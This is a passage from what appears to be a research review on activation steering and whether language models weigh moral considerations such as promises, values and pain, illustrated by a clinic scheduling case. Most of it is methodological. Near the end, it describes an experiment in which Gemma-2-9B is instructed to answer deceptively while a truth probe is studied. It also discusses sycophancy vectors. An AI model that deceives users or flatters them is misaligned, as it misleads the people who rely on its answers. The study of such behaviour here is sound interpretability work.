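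Steering doesn't always fail in this way. Xu and Sun used the same method to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice their natural length (the length of the average difference they came from), the tone vectors had an average specificity of 0.28 in Llama and Qwen and 0.22 in OLMo. Some pairs of framework vectors also passed the margin in OLMo at these larger lengths, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it further.

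Suppose a researcher builds a promise vector from the instruction "Keep the promises you have made", and it makes a clinic's assistant more likely to keep Mrs Novak's slot. The vector may mostly represent being given a principle to follow. The researcher could compare it with a vector built from "Give priority to urgent patients". If both vectors favour keeping the slot, the result is no evidence that the assistant had weighed the promise. But if they push in opposite directions, each could still be acting on the answer directly. A better comparison would be a vector that favours the same answer for a different reason, such as one built from "Avoid changing existing bookings". If the promise vector has a much larger effect when a promise is in force than when none is, and the bookings vector doesn't, the comparison does not undermine the inference that the assistant gave the promise weight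 but other considerations outweighed it.

Subtracting one vector from the other removes the part they share and leaves the direction that separates the theories. At its natural length, this direction reproduced about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random direction did. Making it longer raised that to between a quarter and four tenths before the replies deteriorated too much.

Xu and Sun also replaced the last token's state at every layer of the neutral prompt with its state under a theory's instruction. The next token then had the same probabilities as under that instruction, but the full reply recovered at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. Presumably the model keeps attending to the instruction's tokens as it writes. So even if a promise vector at the last token has no effect on the assistant, the promise may still influence the reply through the sentence that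 states it.

The study is limited by its small models, which have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and by the 32 situations behind its main result. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the same classifications, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34). The most important limit is that the scores measure the reasoning a reply expresses, not the reasoning inside the model or the verdict it reaches when the theories conflict, and the clinic cares about the verdict. The study therefore shows that a more Kantian reply under the Kantian vector isn't enough to conclude that the model was already giving weight to Kantian reasons. It doesn't show that a model lacks those reasons, and the prompting results show that all three models can tell the theories apart.

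### Moral steering without a competing vector

Two other studies from 2026 steered moral reasoning without this control. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) let a user choose how utilitarian or deontological a model should be on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for layers where the model used the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) for both theories but different units after them, and suppressed the units used only for the unwanted theory. They then derived two directions from the resulting activations to adjust the balance more finely. Llama-2-7B followed the setting closely on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When the setting was 60% utilitarian, for example, the measured share was 62%.

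Yuan and colleagues calculated the share by comparing the probabilities that the first token after "From a" in the reply would begin "utilitarianism" or "deontology". They had also chosen units that aligned with the first token of the theory's name in the model's output layer, so a good result could come largely from control over the name. The two shares always add up to 100%, so the measure can't show whether a reply applies both theories more strongly. The simpler form of the method, which only suppresses units, even moved one model, Vicuna, the wrong way, lowering its utilitarian share from 81% to 61% when the setting was fully utilitarian.

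Yuan and colleagues can still claim precise control over which theory a reply names, and they report that human evaluation supports the method. A clinic could use the method to get replies that talk about duties, but its success wouldn't show that duties had already been influencing the model's decisions.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) studied verdicts, which are closer to the clinic's problem. The prompts described an action and asked whether it was acceptable, either given some rule or considering its effects on people. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one direction separated the rule prompts from the effects prompts and was almost unrelated to whether the correct answer was permissive. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along this direction moved the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random vectors at the same strength. Rewriting the question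 had an effect of similar size, which makes the result more credible.

Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the consequences supported opposite answers. Steering raised accuracy on the rule questions from 40% to 70% and changed no answers on the consequence questions. Shi's argument that a general push towards "acceptable" can't explain this difference seems too strong. The log-odds on the consequence questions also moved, by an average of 2.6 units, but according to Shi the model was already too confident there for its answers to flip. A general push would also flip only the answers that were close to even, and the whole difference is three flipped answers.

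The direction may also track wording. On newly written questions, a probe identified the framing 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search did so 75% of the time. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, likewise found that probes for five ethical frameworks depended partly on surface features of the test templates. Shi's ablation of the direction at one layer had almost no selective effect, so the model's judgements don't seem to depend on it. Shi concludes only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed. The evidence supports that claim well, but it doesn't show whether a model that broke a rule had given the rule any weight.

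### The meaning of an answer or its label

Researchers often give a model labelled options, such as "A" for keeping the slot and "B" for giving it away. If they build a steering vector with the same labels, it may push the model towards a letter rather than the choice the letter stands for. Gao and colleagues tested for this by keeping the vector fixed and changing the labels, which they call cross-encoding evaluation.

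The experiment used NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting. While the vectors were being built, the answer label A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. If the labels are then changed so that A means expected, a vector meant to push answers from taboo to expected should favour A if it acts on meaning, but still favour C if it acts on the label.

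The vectors mostly pushed the models towards an answer's label rather than its meaning. With the original labels, they moved four models towards the intended answer by an average of 4.6 units on a log-probability scale. Under the five other assignments of letters to answers, the push towards the original letters was between 3.0 and 4.1 units, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when the options were relabelled X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. Reordering the rows showed that it didn't depend only on an option's position in the list.

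Gao and colleagues also identified the directions in which a small change most affects the model's choice between letters. The part of the vector along those directions made up only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the label effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. So a vector can act almost entirely through the answer labels even when it looks mostly unrelated to them.

The results weren't uniform. The Qwen model followed meaning more than labels when the researchers varied labels and row order together. The vectors for Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday actions rated bad, ok or good, also followed meaning more than labels under all five new assignments. The Social Chemistry result may partly reflect the choice of layer, because the researchers steered at middle layers, where the NormBank vectors also slightly favoured meaning.

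A clinic that tests only one labelling therefore can't take a rise in "keep the slot" as evidence about promises. Even if the effect survives swapping the labels, the vector might still be pushing the model directly towards keeping the slot. Free-text answers are a further check. Published vectors for refusal made two Llama-2 models favour the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but didn't make them refuse more in open conversation. The vectors for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) increased it in conversation but not in the multiple-choice test. It would be best to measure the assistant's decision in the same format it uses to book appointments.

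### Agreement with opinions and with facts

A vector may also look specific because researchers test only the cases they want to change. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) built a vector for Llama-3-8B from the difference between the model's activations when it disagreed with a user and when it agreed. The vector should reduce sycophancy, but it might also make the model disagree with true statements. Buchan had users state both sides of each topic, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round.

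Testing both sides of each question first showed which agreement was sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually disagreed with the reverse, so it apparently had a stable preference. On seven topics, such as cats and dogs, it agreed with whatever the user said. Before steering, the rate of this sycophantic agreement was 93%, and the rate of agreement with well-established facts was 96%. Steering cut the first by 89% and the second by 14%. The vector had captured a general tendency to disagree, although it reduced sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement.

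The average rates imply a fall of roughly five units of log-odds for the sycophantic topics and under two for the facts, so the difference isn't just an effect of the percentage scale. The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied fairly distinct regions, but the vector was almost equally aligned with both. Buchan suggests that the two kinds of agreement may diverge later, as the model generates its reply, or that individual attention heads may encode a difference that is hard to see in the activations as a whole.

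Comparing the promise vector's effect with and without Mrs Novak's confirmation assumes that any answer-level effect is the same size in both situations. Buchan's experiment casts doubt on that assumption, because one general push had about three times the effect on one kind of statement as on another, even though the model agreed with both about equally often at the start. A promise vector that works better after a confirmation might therefore show only that the assistant's decision is easier to change there. The researcher could check this with a vector unrelated to promises. If confirmation makes every vector more effective, the comparison is weak evidence about promises, but if it mainly amplifies the promise vector, the inference still stands.

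The vector's effect also depended on the prompt. Most of Buchan's prompts asked the model to talk like a friend, and under the friendly prompt the vector lowered agreement with true statements by about three points. With a neutral prompt and a smaller dose, the same vector lowered agreement from 100% to 70%. The size of the response to a vector therefore does not directly measure how much weight a consideration has. Buchan could test specificity in only one model, because the method barely reduced sycophancy in Mistral-7B.

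### Vectors taken just before the model acts

A steering vector's effect also depends on where its activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the text and tokens they built the vectors from. They tried to make three models mention a concept such as coffee, adopt a style, refuse requests or talk nonsense. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, after a search for the best layer and dose. Vectors averaged over replies that already showed the behaviour succeeded 20% of the time.

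This is surprising if a vector works by representing the target concept, since activations from a reply that keeps mentioning coffee surely represent coffee. Ye and colleagues think the strongest vectors capture what the model is about to do. They tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. The model has to find the opposite before it answers "small" to "big", but not once the answer is written. Activations from just before the answer steered the models far better than activations from text that already contained it.

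They then took vectors built from prompts together with replies and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the pre-answer vectors. The success rate fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma, from 23% to 15% in Llama and from 53% to 33% in Qwen. Therefore, even with vectors built from finished text, much of the effect came from the model's preparation for what came next.

For the clinic's question, a vector's strength is therefore a poor reason to trust it. If the researcher records activations just before the assistant replies, they may contain both the promise and the decision to keep the slot. Trying many vectors and choosing the one that changes the decision most may well select a vector that represents the decision. Gao and colleagues found a related problem with answer labels. Their label effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 in probability when they built the vector at the end of the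 scenario, before the options appeared. A promise vector built from the sentence that mentions the promise is probably less mixed with the decision, but it may be too weak to change anything.

Ye and colleagues also improved their vectors by subtracting the activations for the same final lines without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour. In Gemma, this raised the success rate from 29% with a simple average to 86%. The subtraction removes the effect of wording unrelated to the behaviour, but it can't separate a reason from the decision it supports, because removing the instruction removes both. The strength of a vector therefore doesn't show whether the assistant gave any weight to a promise.

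### Schwartz's circle of values

If vectors for values represent more than answers, the relations between the vectors should match the relations between the values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 values and compared the angles between them with the angles on the circle. With 20 equally spaced values, neighbours are 18° apart, so the theory predicts a cosine similarity of cos(18° × k) between the vectors for two values k steps apart.

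Vectors that summarise differences in activations matched the circle moderately well. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which was not trained to follow instructions, difference-of-means vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the circle's predictions, and the best method reached 0.51. Vectors optimised to produce the desired answers reached at most 0.12, although they changed the targeted value about as well. In the instruction-tuned version, the best method fell to 0.33 and difference of means to 0.24. These correlations are less certain than they would be with 190 independent comparisons, because the 190 pairs of values come from only 20 vectors.

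Steering towards one value with the vectors that fitted the circle also tended to make the model choose answers that expressed compatible values and avoid those that expressed opposing ones. The side effects of the optimised vectors showed almost no such pattern. A vector that makes a model choose more benevolent answers may therefore have no systematic connection with benevolence, so researchers who want to study values should avoid building vectors by optimising the answer.

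A good fit with the circle is harder to interpret. Before comparing the vectors, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 from each one. This is reasonable for studying how values differ, but it also removes the kind of shared part that dominated the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. A vector could therefore fit the circle after this subtraction even if most of its effect came from what it shares with the vectors for every other value. The fit makes it more plausible that the remainder represents something about a particular value. But a model could learn from novels and psychology textbooks that people who value loyalty also tend to keep their word, and still give no weight to its promise to Mrs Novak.

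## Experiments that steer one value against another

A promise vector can reveal an outweighed promise only if the researcher tests it in a situation where something competes with the promise. Few studies have done this with any value. The closest studies either make two values conflict and measure which one the model favors, or steer a value while something else opposes it. Their results exclude fewer of the three explanations than one might hope, often because the studies measure a value only relative to other values.

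### Ten values on one axis

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) asked whether conflicts between different values share a common structure inside a model. They chose ten values, including honesty, helpfulness, privacy and autonomy, and wrote 379 requests that each set two of them against each other. In one, a user asks for a five-star review of a café he has never visited, so helpfulness conflicts with honesty. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered the requests, often with an instruction about which value should come first. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values. The researchers then subtracted the second value's score from the first's, so a positive difference means that the reply favoured the first value.

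For each pair of values, Che and Wu found the direction in the activations that best predicts this difference. They then looked for a single axis that captures as much as possible of all these directions. Finally, they gave each value i a number λᵢ, its loading, so that the difference between two loadings matches how far that pair's direction lies along the axis. If z is the activation's position on the axis, the predicted margin between values i and j is

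m = (λᵢ − λⱼ)·z

The method also allows several axes, in which case λ and z are lists of numbers, but a second axis added little.

Loadings can predict a conflict that was left out of the fitting. For example, the margin between honesty and privacy can be predicted from how each relates to other values. Che and Wu tested whether such predictions ranked replies that broke the stated priority above replies that respected it. The five models' average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The predictions were better for conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

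These scores come from activations averaged over the whole reply, by which time the model has resolved the conflict. But activations at the end of the prompt already help to predict which value will win. When Che and Wu used these activations, along with some labelled replies from the pair they were predicting, scores for three Qwen models were between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the text. For the clinic, it is harder to tell whether the losing value had any weight.

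### Why the margins have no zero

The loadings can't answer that, because adding the same constant k to all of them leaves every margin unchanged:

(λᵢ + k) − (λⱼ + k) = λᵢ − λⱼ

Suppose z is 1 and the clinic's assistant has loadings of 2 for the promise, 5 for the urgent need and 3 for the order of the waiting list. The first two numbers are the weights from the earlier example of an outweighed promise. Subtracting 2 from every loading turns this case into the example in which the model ignores promises.

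| | Promise outweighed | Promise has no weight | Loadings that sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 2 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Urgent need | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Waiting list | 3 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Promise minus urgent need | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Promise minus waiting list | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Similarly, you could know all the differences in height between ten towns without knowing whether any is at sea level. Che and Wu acknowledge that the common offset is arbitrary and remove it by making the loadings sum to zero. This gives the last column, where the promise has a negative loading even if it counts in favour of keeping the slot.

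Fitting more pairs of values doesn't locate the zero point, since each pair only adds another difference. To find it, a researcher needs requests in which only one value is at stake, or neither, such as the clinic's prompt without the urgent patient or without the promise. All of Che and Wu's requests contain a conflict, so they can't be used to find the zero point.

Che and Wu rescaled each pair's direction to length one before fitting, so even the gap between two loadings reflects how closely the pair's direction lines up with the shared axis, which isn't quite the same as a difference in weight. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap between honesty and privacy was only 0.007, but the prediction for that pair scored 0.93.

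The margin also omits the separate scores that the judge, Kimi K2.6, gave the two values, so a reply that scores 90 and 80 has the same margin as one that scores 20 and 10. An assistant that gives away Mrs Novak's slot but offers her the first one tomorrow would presumably earn some credit for the promise, while one that simply cancels would earn none. Like an apology, the offer would be only weak evidence that the promise still counted, but the promise's score would be more relevant than the margin.

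### Pushing a value that has lost

Che and Wu also steered one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 12, they set the activation's component along a direction to plus 30% of the activation's typical length, then to minus 30%. They call the resulting change in the judged difference the swing. It averaged 42.8 points over eight pairs when they composed the direction from other pairs. Directions fitted to the pair itself gave 59.0 points, and random directions gave 3.2. The judged difference runs from −100 to 100, so the first two effects are large.

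Some of these experiments involve a value that had been losing badly. Without steering, replies to the privacy requests averaged −71.5 points, favouring autonomy over privacy. Steering along that pair's own direction raised the average by 85.7 points between the negative and positive doses. Since the average at the negative dose can't be below −100, the average at the positive dose must have been at least −14.3. The positive dose therefore moved the average at least 57 points towards privacy from its unsteered level, which might seem to show that privacy had been outweighed.

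However, Che and Wu derived the steering directions by comparing activations in replies to the same request, some favouring privacy and others favouring autonomy. Since the considerations in the request were the same every time and only the outcome differed, the vector may well represent a reply that protects privacy. It could then have the same effect in a model that had given the friend's or customer's privacy no weight. Fixing the component also overwrites whatever the model had computed along that direction, so the result doesn't show what was there before.

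In one of the published requests, a user says that a friend has agreed to let him share the story of her breakup, and he wants to put the details in a newsletter. If she did agree, her consent arguably cancels the privacy consideration, and autonomy has nothing to outweigh. Che and Wu treat the request as a conflict between privacy and autonomy and do not vary the consent. Their longest set of written rules also contains a possible defeater, that users control the disclosure of their own information but not of other people's. They kept that rule throughout, so they did not observe what happens without it.

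The directions were not very specific to the values they were named after either. Che and Wu steered each of ten pairs with the directions for the other nine, and 86% of these 90 combinations produced a swing of more than ten points towards the expected side. A single shared axis produced an average swing of 52.1 points, compared with 50.4 for the ten separate directions. Much of the effect may therefore come from a general contrast between protecting people and doing what the user asks, and I expect these directions to do badly on the competing-target test.

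The steering results therefore exclude none of the three explanations for a value that lost. *Constitutional Value Potentials* does not claim that they do, and its discussion calls for further causal tests to identify the model's mechanism. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also tests value vectors on dilemmas in which two values conflict. It compares steered responses with unsteered ones and counts wins, ties and losses. A win shows that steering strengthened the expression of the target value, but not whether that value influenced the unsteered response at all.

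### Pain against points

The conflict is simpler when one of the competing considerations is a score. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had language models play a game in which either the highest-scoring option came with a stated amount of pain or a lower-scoring option came with a stated amount of pleasure. Several models gave up points, and they were more likely to do so as the stated intensity rose.

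If a model accepts a pain of 3 out of 10 for an extra point but refuses a pain of 8, it may have given the milder pain some weight, but less than the point. It could also be ignoring any pain below a threshold, such as 5. Below the level where the model switches, the log-odds of accepting should fall steadily as the pain increases if the model weighs it, and stay flat if it doesn't.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, took the same game inside a model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. The model chose between 1, 2 and 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 brought pain in some prompts, and choosing 2 brought pleasure in others. The prompts gave the intensity either as a rating from 1 to 10 or in words, such as "mild". Before looking at any activations, Bianco and Shiller counted the choices:

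| Prompt | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain, rated | 4 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain, in words | 4 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure, rated | 7 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure, in words | 2 | 1 | 397 |

The model avoided the painful option almost every time, even when the pain was only 1 out of 10, so the extra point is the consideration that might be outweighed. The model clearly responds to that point when there is no pain, because it then always chose option 3. It also still responded to points when option 3 was painful, choosing whichever of the two painless options had more points 494 times out of 498. But as in Kamm's case of the burning child, a reason can count in choosing between some alternatives and not others. The pain might outweigh the third point or stop it from counting at all, and these results are consistent with both. Offering 100 points for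 option 3 would help to distinguish the two, since the model should accept the pain for enough points if pain merely outweighs them.

The model chose the extra point over pleasure described in words 397 times out of 400, so pleasure in this format is a better candidate for a consideration that a model recognises but does not act on. Yet the same model nearly always gave up the point for pleasure rated with a number, even when the rating was very low. A model that weighed the amount of pleasure should not prefer 1 out of 10 to "extremely intense", so the format apparently matters more than the amount.

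It is also unclear which option the pleasure was attached to. Bianco and Shiller say it was option 2, but they describe the pleasure prompt as the pain prompt with one word replaced, which would make it option 3. If it was option 3, the model avoided that option whenever a prompt rated the feeling attached to it, whether the feeling was good or bad.

### What weighing predicts for a pleasure vector

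Bianco and Shiller then examined the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. Probes perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, even in the earliest layers. This is unsurprising, because the prompts use different words and the researchers scored the probes on their training prompts. Counting words alone gave a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

The steering vector was a difference-of-means vector pointing from pain prompts to pleasure prompts, rescaled to length one. At the last token in layer 15, the margin, or log-odds of choosing 2 rather than 3, was 1.25 without steering, which is a 78% chance of choosing 2 over 3. A dose of +200 raised the margin by 0.94, bringing that chance to 90%, and a dose of −200 lowered it by 1.56, bringing the chance to 42%. Doses between −2 and 2 had no visible effect.

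A model that weighs pleasure should not respond in this way. Pain on option 3 and pleasure on option 2 are both reasons to choose option 2. Pushing the model towards pleasure should make option 2 more attractive in a pleasure prompt, but in a pain prompt it should make option 3 seem less painful, which is a reason to choose 3. For illustration, suppose that the extra point has a weight of 1.75, that pain and pleasure each have a weight of 3, and that a dose adds or removes half of the feeling. Both prompts then start at the measured margin of 1.25.

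| | Margin with pain on 3 | Margin with pleasure on 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Steering towards pleasure | −0.25 | +2.75 | +1.25 |
| Steering towards pain | +2.75 | −0.25 | +1.25 |
| One feeling replaced by the other | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Both feelings removed | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 |

If the model weighs the two values, steering should therefore have opposite effects in the two kinds of prompt, and these may cancel in the average. Bianco and Shiller report only the average for steering, so a rise of 0.94 could be what remains of two larger effects or a small push towards option 2 in every prompt. The correlation of 0.94 between dose and the probability of choosing 2 over 3 favours the second reading. It covers 38 data points, which would fit two prompts at each of the 19 doses. If these were a pain prompt and a pleasure prompt, the probability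 apparently moved in the same direction in both, whereas weighing predicts opposite directions.

If the pleasure was really on option 3 and the model weighs it against other considerations, steering towards pleasure should make option 3 more attractive in both kinds of prompt, and the margin should fall. However, the margin rose at layer 15.

Patching in the average activation from pain or pleasure prompts left the margin at exactly 1.25, which is also hard to interpret. This result is consistent with weighing, because the patch can replace one reason to choose 2 with another (fourth row of the table). Ablation is more informative. Removing both feelings should reduce the margin by three units in this example, but it fell by only 0.125. This is evidence against a large weight passing through this direction at the last token of layer 15. Weighing could still happen elsewhere, because the 26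 later layers can still use information from the words "pain" and "pleasure" at earlier tokens.

The effect had the opposite sign at layer 13. A dose of +200 lowered the margin by 0.69 and a dose of −200 raised it by 0.56. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model re-encodes the information between layers. Alternatively, the average may combine two opposite effects, with a different one larger at layer 13.

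The flat response at small doses may also be due to rounding. If the effect were proportional to the dose, then based on the effect at 200, a dose of 2 would change the margin by only about 0.01. All the reported margins are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that rounding would have hidden such a small change.

More basically, the effects at ±200 may have little to do with pleasure. As a check on their method, Bianco and Shiller steered along the direction that separates the answers "2" and "3" in the model's output layer. The same doses moved the margin by +49.8 and −59.2, 38 to 53 times as much as the pleasure vector did. So a vector that overlapped with this direction by only 2 or 3% could produce the effects they attribute to pleasure. The model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by nearly 2%. Without random vectors for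 comparison, we can't tell whether the pleasure vector did more than a random one would have.

### Pleasantness with no rival

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided most of these problems. They told a model that it was in one of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and asked it to describe its experience there. After six visits to each zone, the model chose where to continue. They steered the model towards pleasant or unpleasant states only while it processed visits to one randomly chosen zone, and switched the steering off before the choice.

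In the strictest version, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering, and every condition used the same text. The conditions differed only in the stored results of earlier computation, which the model uses to write each new word. More pleasant steering still made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and the effect grew with the dose. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

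A vector that favoured one answer could not have produced this result, because the steering was off at the moment of choice and the steered zone was random. The result is therefore good evidence that these five models give weight to something like a zone's pleasantness, which excludes the third explanation for this kind of choice. But neither zone offered any other advantage, so the experiment did not test whether another consideration could outweigh pleasantness. In the clinic example, Berg and Kaiser measured the weight of a promise when there was no urgent patient. If the unpleasant zone had given more points and the model had chosen it, their method might have shown whether pleasantness still weighed against that choice.

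It is less clear what the model was weighing. Steering had about as large an effect when the same passages described somebody else's visit, and it shifted the model's predictions about a person who had been to neither zone just as much. It seems to have changed how good the zone appeared to anyone, much as a favourable review would. In the clinic case, the equivalent would be a vector that made the promise to Mrs Novak seem more binding, which would be enough to test whether the assistant's choice depends on how binding the promise seems.

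### Steering moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a vector for each foundation by comparing about 200 short descriptions of wrongdoing with descriptions of people who merely break social conventions. They steered 14 models with these vectors, scaled to up to 20% of the activation's typical length, and measured each model's answers to a standard questionnaire about the five foundations.

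In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the steered foundation rose almost linearly with the dose. This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because a combination passed if a single layer worked. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those that met their standard for linearity. A vector that made a model agree more strongly with any moral statement might also pass.

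More importantly for the clinic, the questionnaire doesn't make the foundations compete. A model can rate both care and authority highly, but the assistant has to choose which patient gets an appointment. The results suggest that the vectors can change how strongly a model endorses a concern when asked about it, but they provide little evidence about cases where other concerns outweigh it.

Yu and colleagues came closer to creating a conflict between values by steering models with a vector that runs from authority to care. They predicted that pushing a model towards care would raise its scores for universalism and benevolence on a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values, and lower its scores for tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader groups of values, 76% of 84 results had the predicted sign. Four models matched all the predictions, including a prediction about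 political views, while the base version of Mistral-7B matched none. The changes were small. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which responded more than most, the strongest steering lowered the conformity score by about 0.24 on a six-point scale.

The scoring can produce this pattern even if care did not suppress conformity. Following Schwartz's usual procedure, Yu and colleagues subtracted the model's average rating from its rating for each value. Suppose a model rates benevolence and conformity at 4 each, and steering raises only benevolence, to 5. The average rises to 4.5, so the adjusted score for benevolence rises from 0 to +0.5 and the one for conformity falls from 0 to −0.5, even though the model still rates conformity at 4.

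This is another form of the problem with Che and Wu's loadings, because adding a constant to every rating leaves the adjusted scores unchanged. The vector is similarly ambiguous. It is the average activation for care minus the average for authority, so it might strengthen care, weaken authority or do both. Abootorabi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their vectors by contrasting answers that express a value with neutral answers. But when they steered towards one value and the model chose fewer answers that expressed an opposing one, the opposing value might have lost weight, or it might have kept its weight and been outweighed by the strengthened value.

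### Steering opposed values together

If considerations add, the effect of steering two at once should equal the sum of the effects of steering each alone. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of values in ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, by steering with prompts rather than vectors. Each prompt described a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and the model answered as that person. Another model then ranked the reply against texts with known scores, and this ranking gave the reply a score from −10 to 10 for each value.

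Similar values combined roughly as addition predicts. Asking strongly for one value and slightly for another shifted the two scores in about the requested proportion. Opposed values did not combine this way. When the prompt asked the model to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one score often fell sharply while the other fell less or rose a little. When a prompt covered five values at once, the one it strongly endorsed largely determined the result. Asking for universalism could lower the conformity score even when the prompt also asked for slightly more conformity.

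A reply that favours one value doesn't show that this value cancelled the other, because a model often can't reject both sides of a choice. Suppose a clinic told its assistant to disregard both promises and urgent needs when assigning an appointment. The assistant would still have to give the appointment to somebody, and its reply would look as if it favoured either the promise or the need. A judge who sees only the reply can't tell whether the losing side had no weight, had less weight or lost an arbitrary choice between equals.

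The scores also have no zero that means the writer gives a value no weight, because Kim and colleagues set zero to correspond to an average text in their collection. They calibrated each value separately and warn against comparing scores across values. A reply that scores 3 for promise-keeping and 6 for helping others therefore doesn't show that helping others had more weight, let alone twice as much.

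The values in *VALUEFLOW* include fidelity, Ross's name for the duty to keep promises. But in the results they plot, Kim and colleagues combined fidelity with reparation, the duty to make up for a wrong, and the two rarely conflict. An experiment that combined fidelity with the duty to help people in need would be closer to the clinic's case.

It is unclear whether vectors would behave like these prompts. Kim and colleagues tried vectors for single values on Qwen3-32B and found only limited control. Other work, such as *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), adds several value vectors at once, but the vectors can interfere with each other. *VIAS* (2026) reviews methods for reducing this interference, such as training the vectors to be at right angles. Without such methods, an overlap between a promise vector and an urgency vector could make it look as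 if urgency had weakened the promise. A researcher could check for this by replacing the urgency vector with a sentence about an urgent patient.

Kim and colleagues also found that a value that seemed impossible to move with one prompt changed with another. On one set of questions, models told to play someone who rejects conformity still scored +4.7 for it on average. When the prompt instead rejected two components of conformity, obeying rules and avoiding offence to other people, the average fell to −1.7. A researcher who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the models' attachment to conformity was fixed, or that the prompt had nothing to act on. Similarly, if a vector for promises has no effect on the clinic's assistant, it would be worth trying one for keeping appointments before concluding that the assistant gives promises no weight.

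## Considerations that a model recognises but does not act on

A model's activations can represent a promise that does not affect its choices, and the same model may well say, if asked, that people should keep their word. A researcher who finds the promise to Mrs Novak in the activations, or gets that reply, therefore still does not know whether the promise affected who got the slot.

### Information that a decision does not use

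*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's (2023) two conditions for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, and the system must use that information in the task it is performing. A probe tests only the first condition because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, later layers may never use information that earlier processing left behind.

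*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about fifty possible answers. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer still identified the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper presents this as evidence that the correct answer was "present but not used". But the probe could also succeed if the model used the information and became somewhat more likely to answer correctly, but still preferred a wrong answer for some other reason. Similarly, a probe that detects a promise can't show whether the promise was outweighed, was defeated, or played no part in the model's choice.

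Interventions can show more. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model followed an instruction to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how much the probe relied on each one and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing shared features changed the model's answer to up to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

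Even the shared features may not have represented whether a statement was true. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". A model that detects true statements in order to lie about them should say "True" more often when it can no longer detect them. The opposite shift suggests that the features partly promoted the answer "True" itself, although the model did not always lie when instructed to.

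Models also differ in how much they use the information they represent. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often identify a concept's category from Qwen3 14B's activations, but changing that information had little effect on the model's output. Two smaller Llama models did fairly well on both tests.

### What moral judgment and declining draw on

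A model can also use a consideration for one purpose and ignore it for another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared how chat models decide whether to decline a request with how they judge whether something is wrong. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

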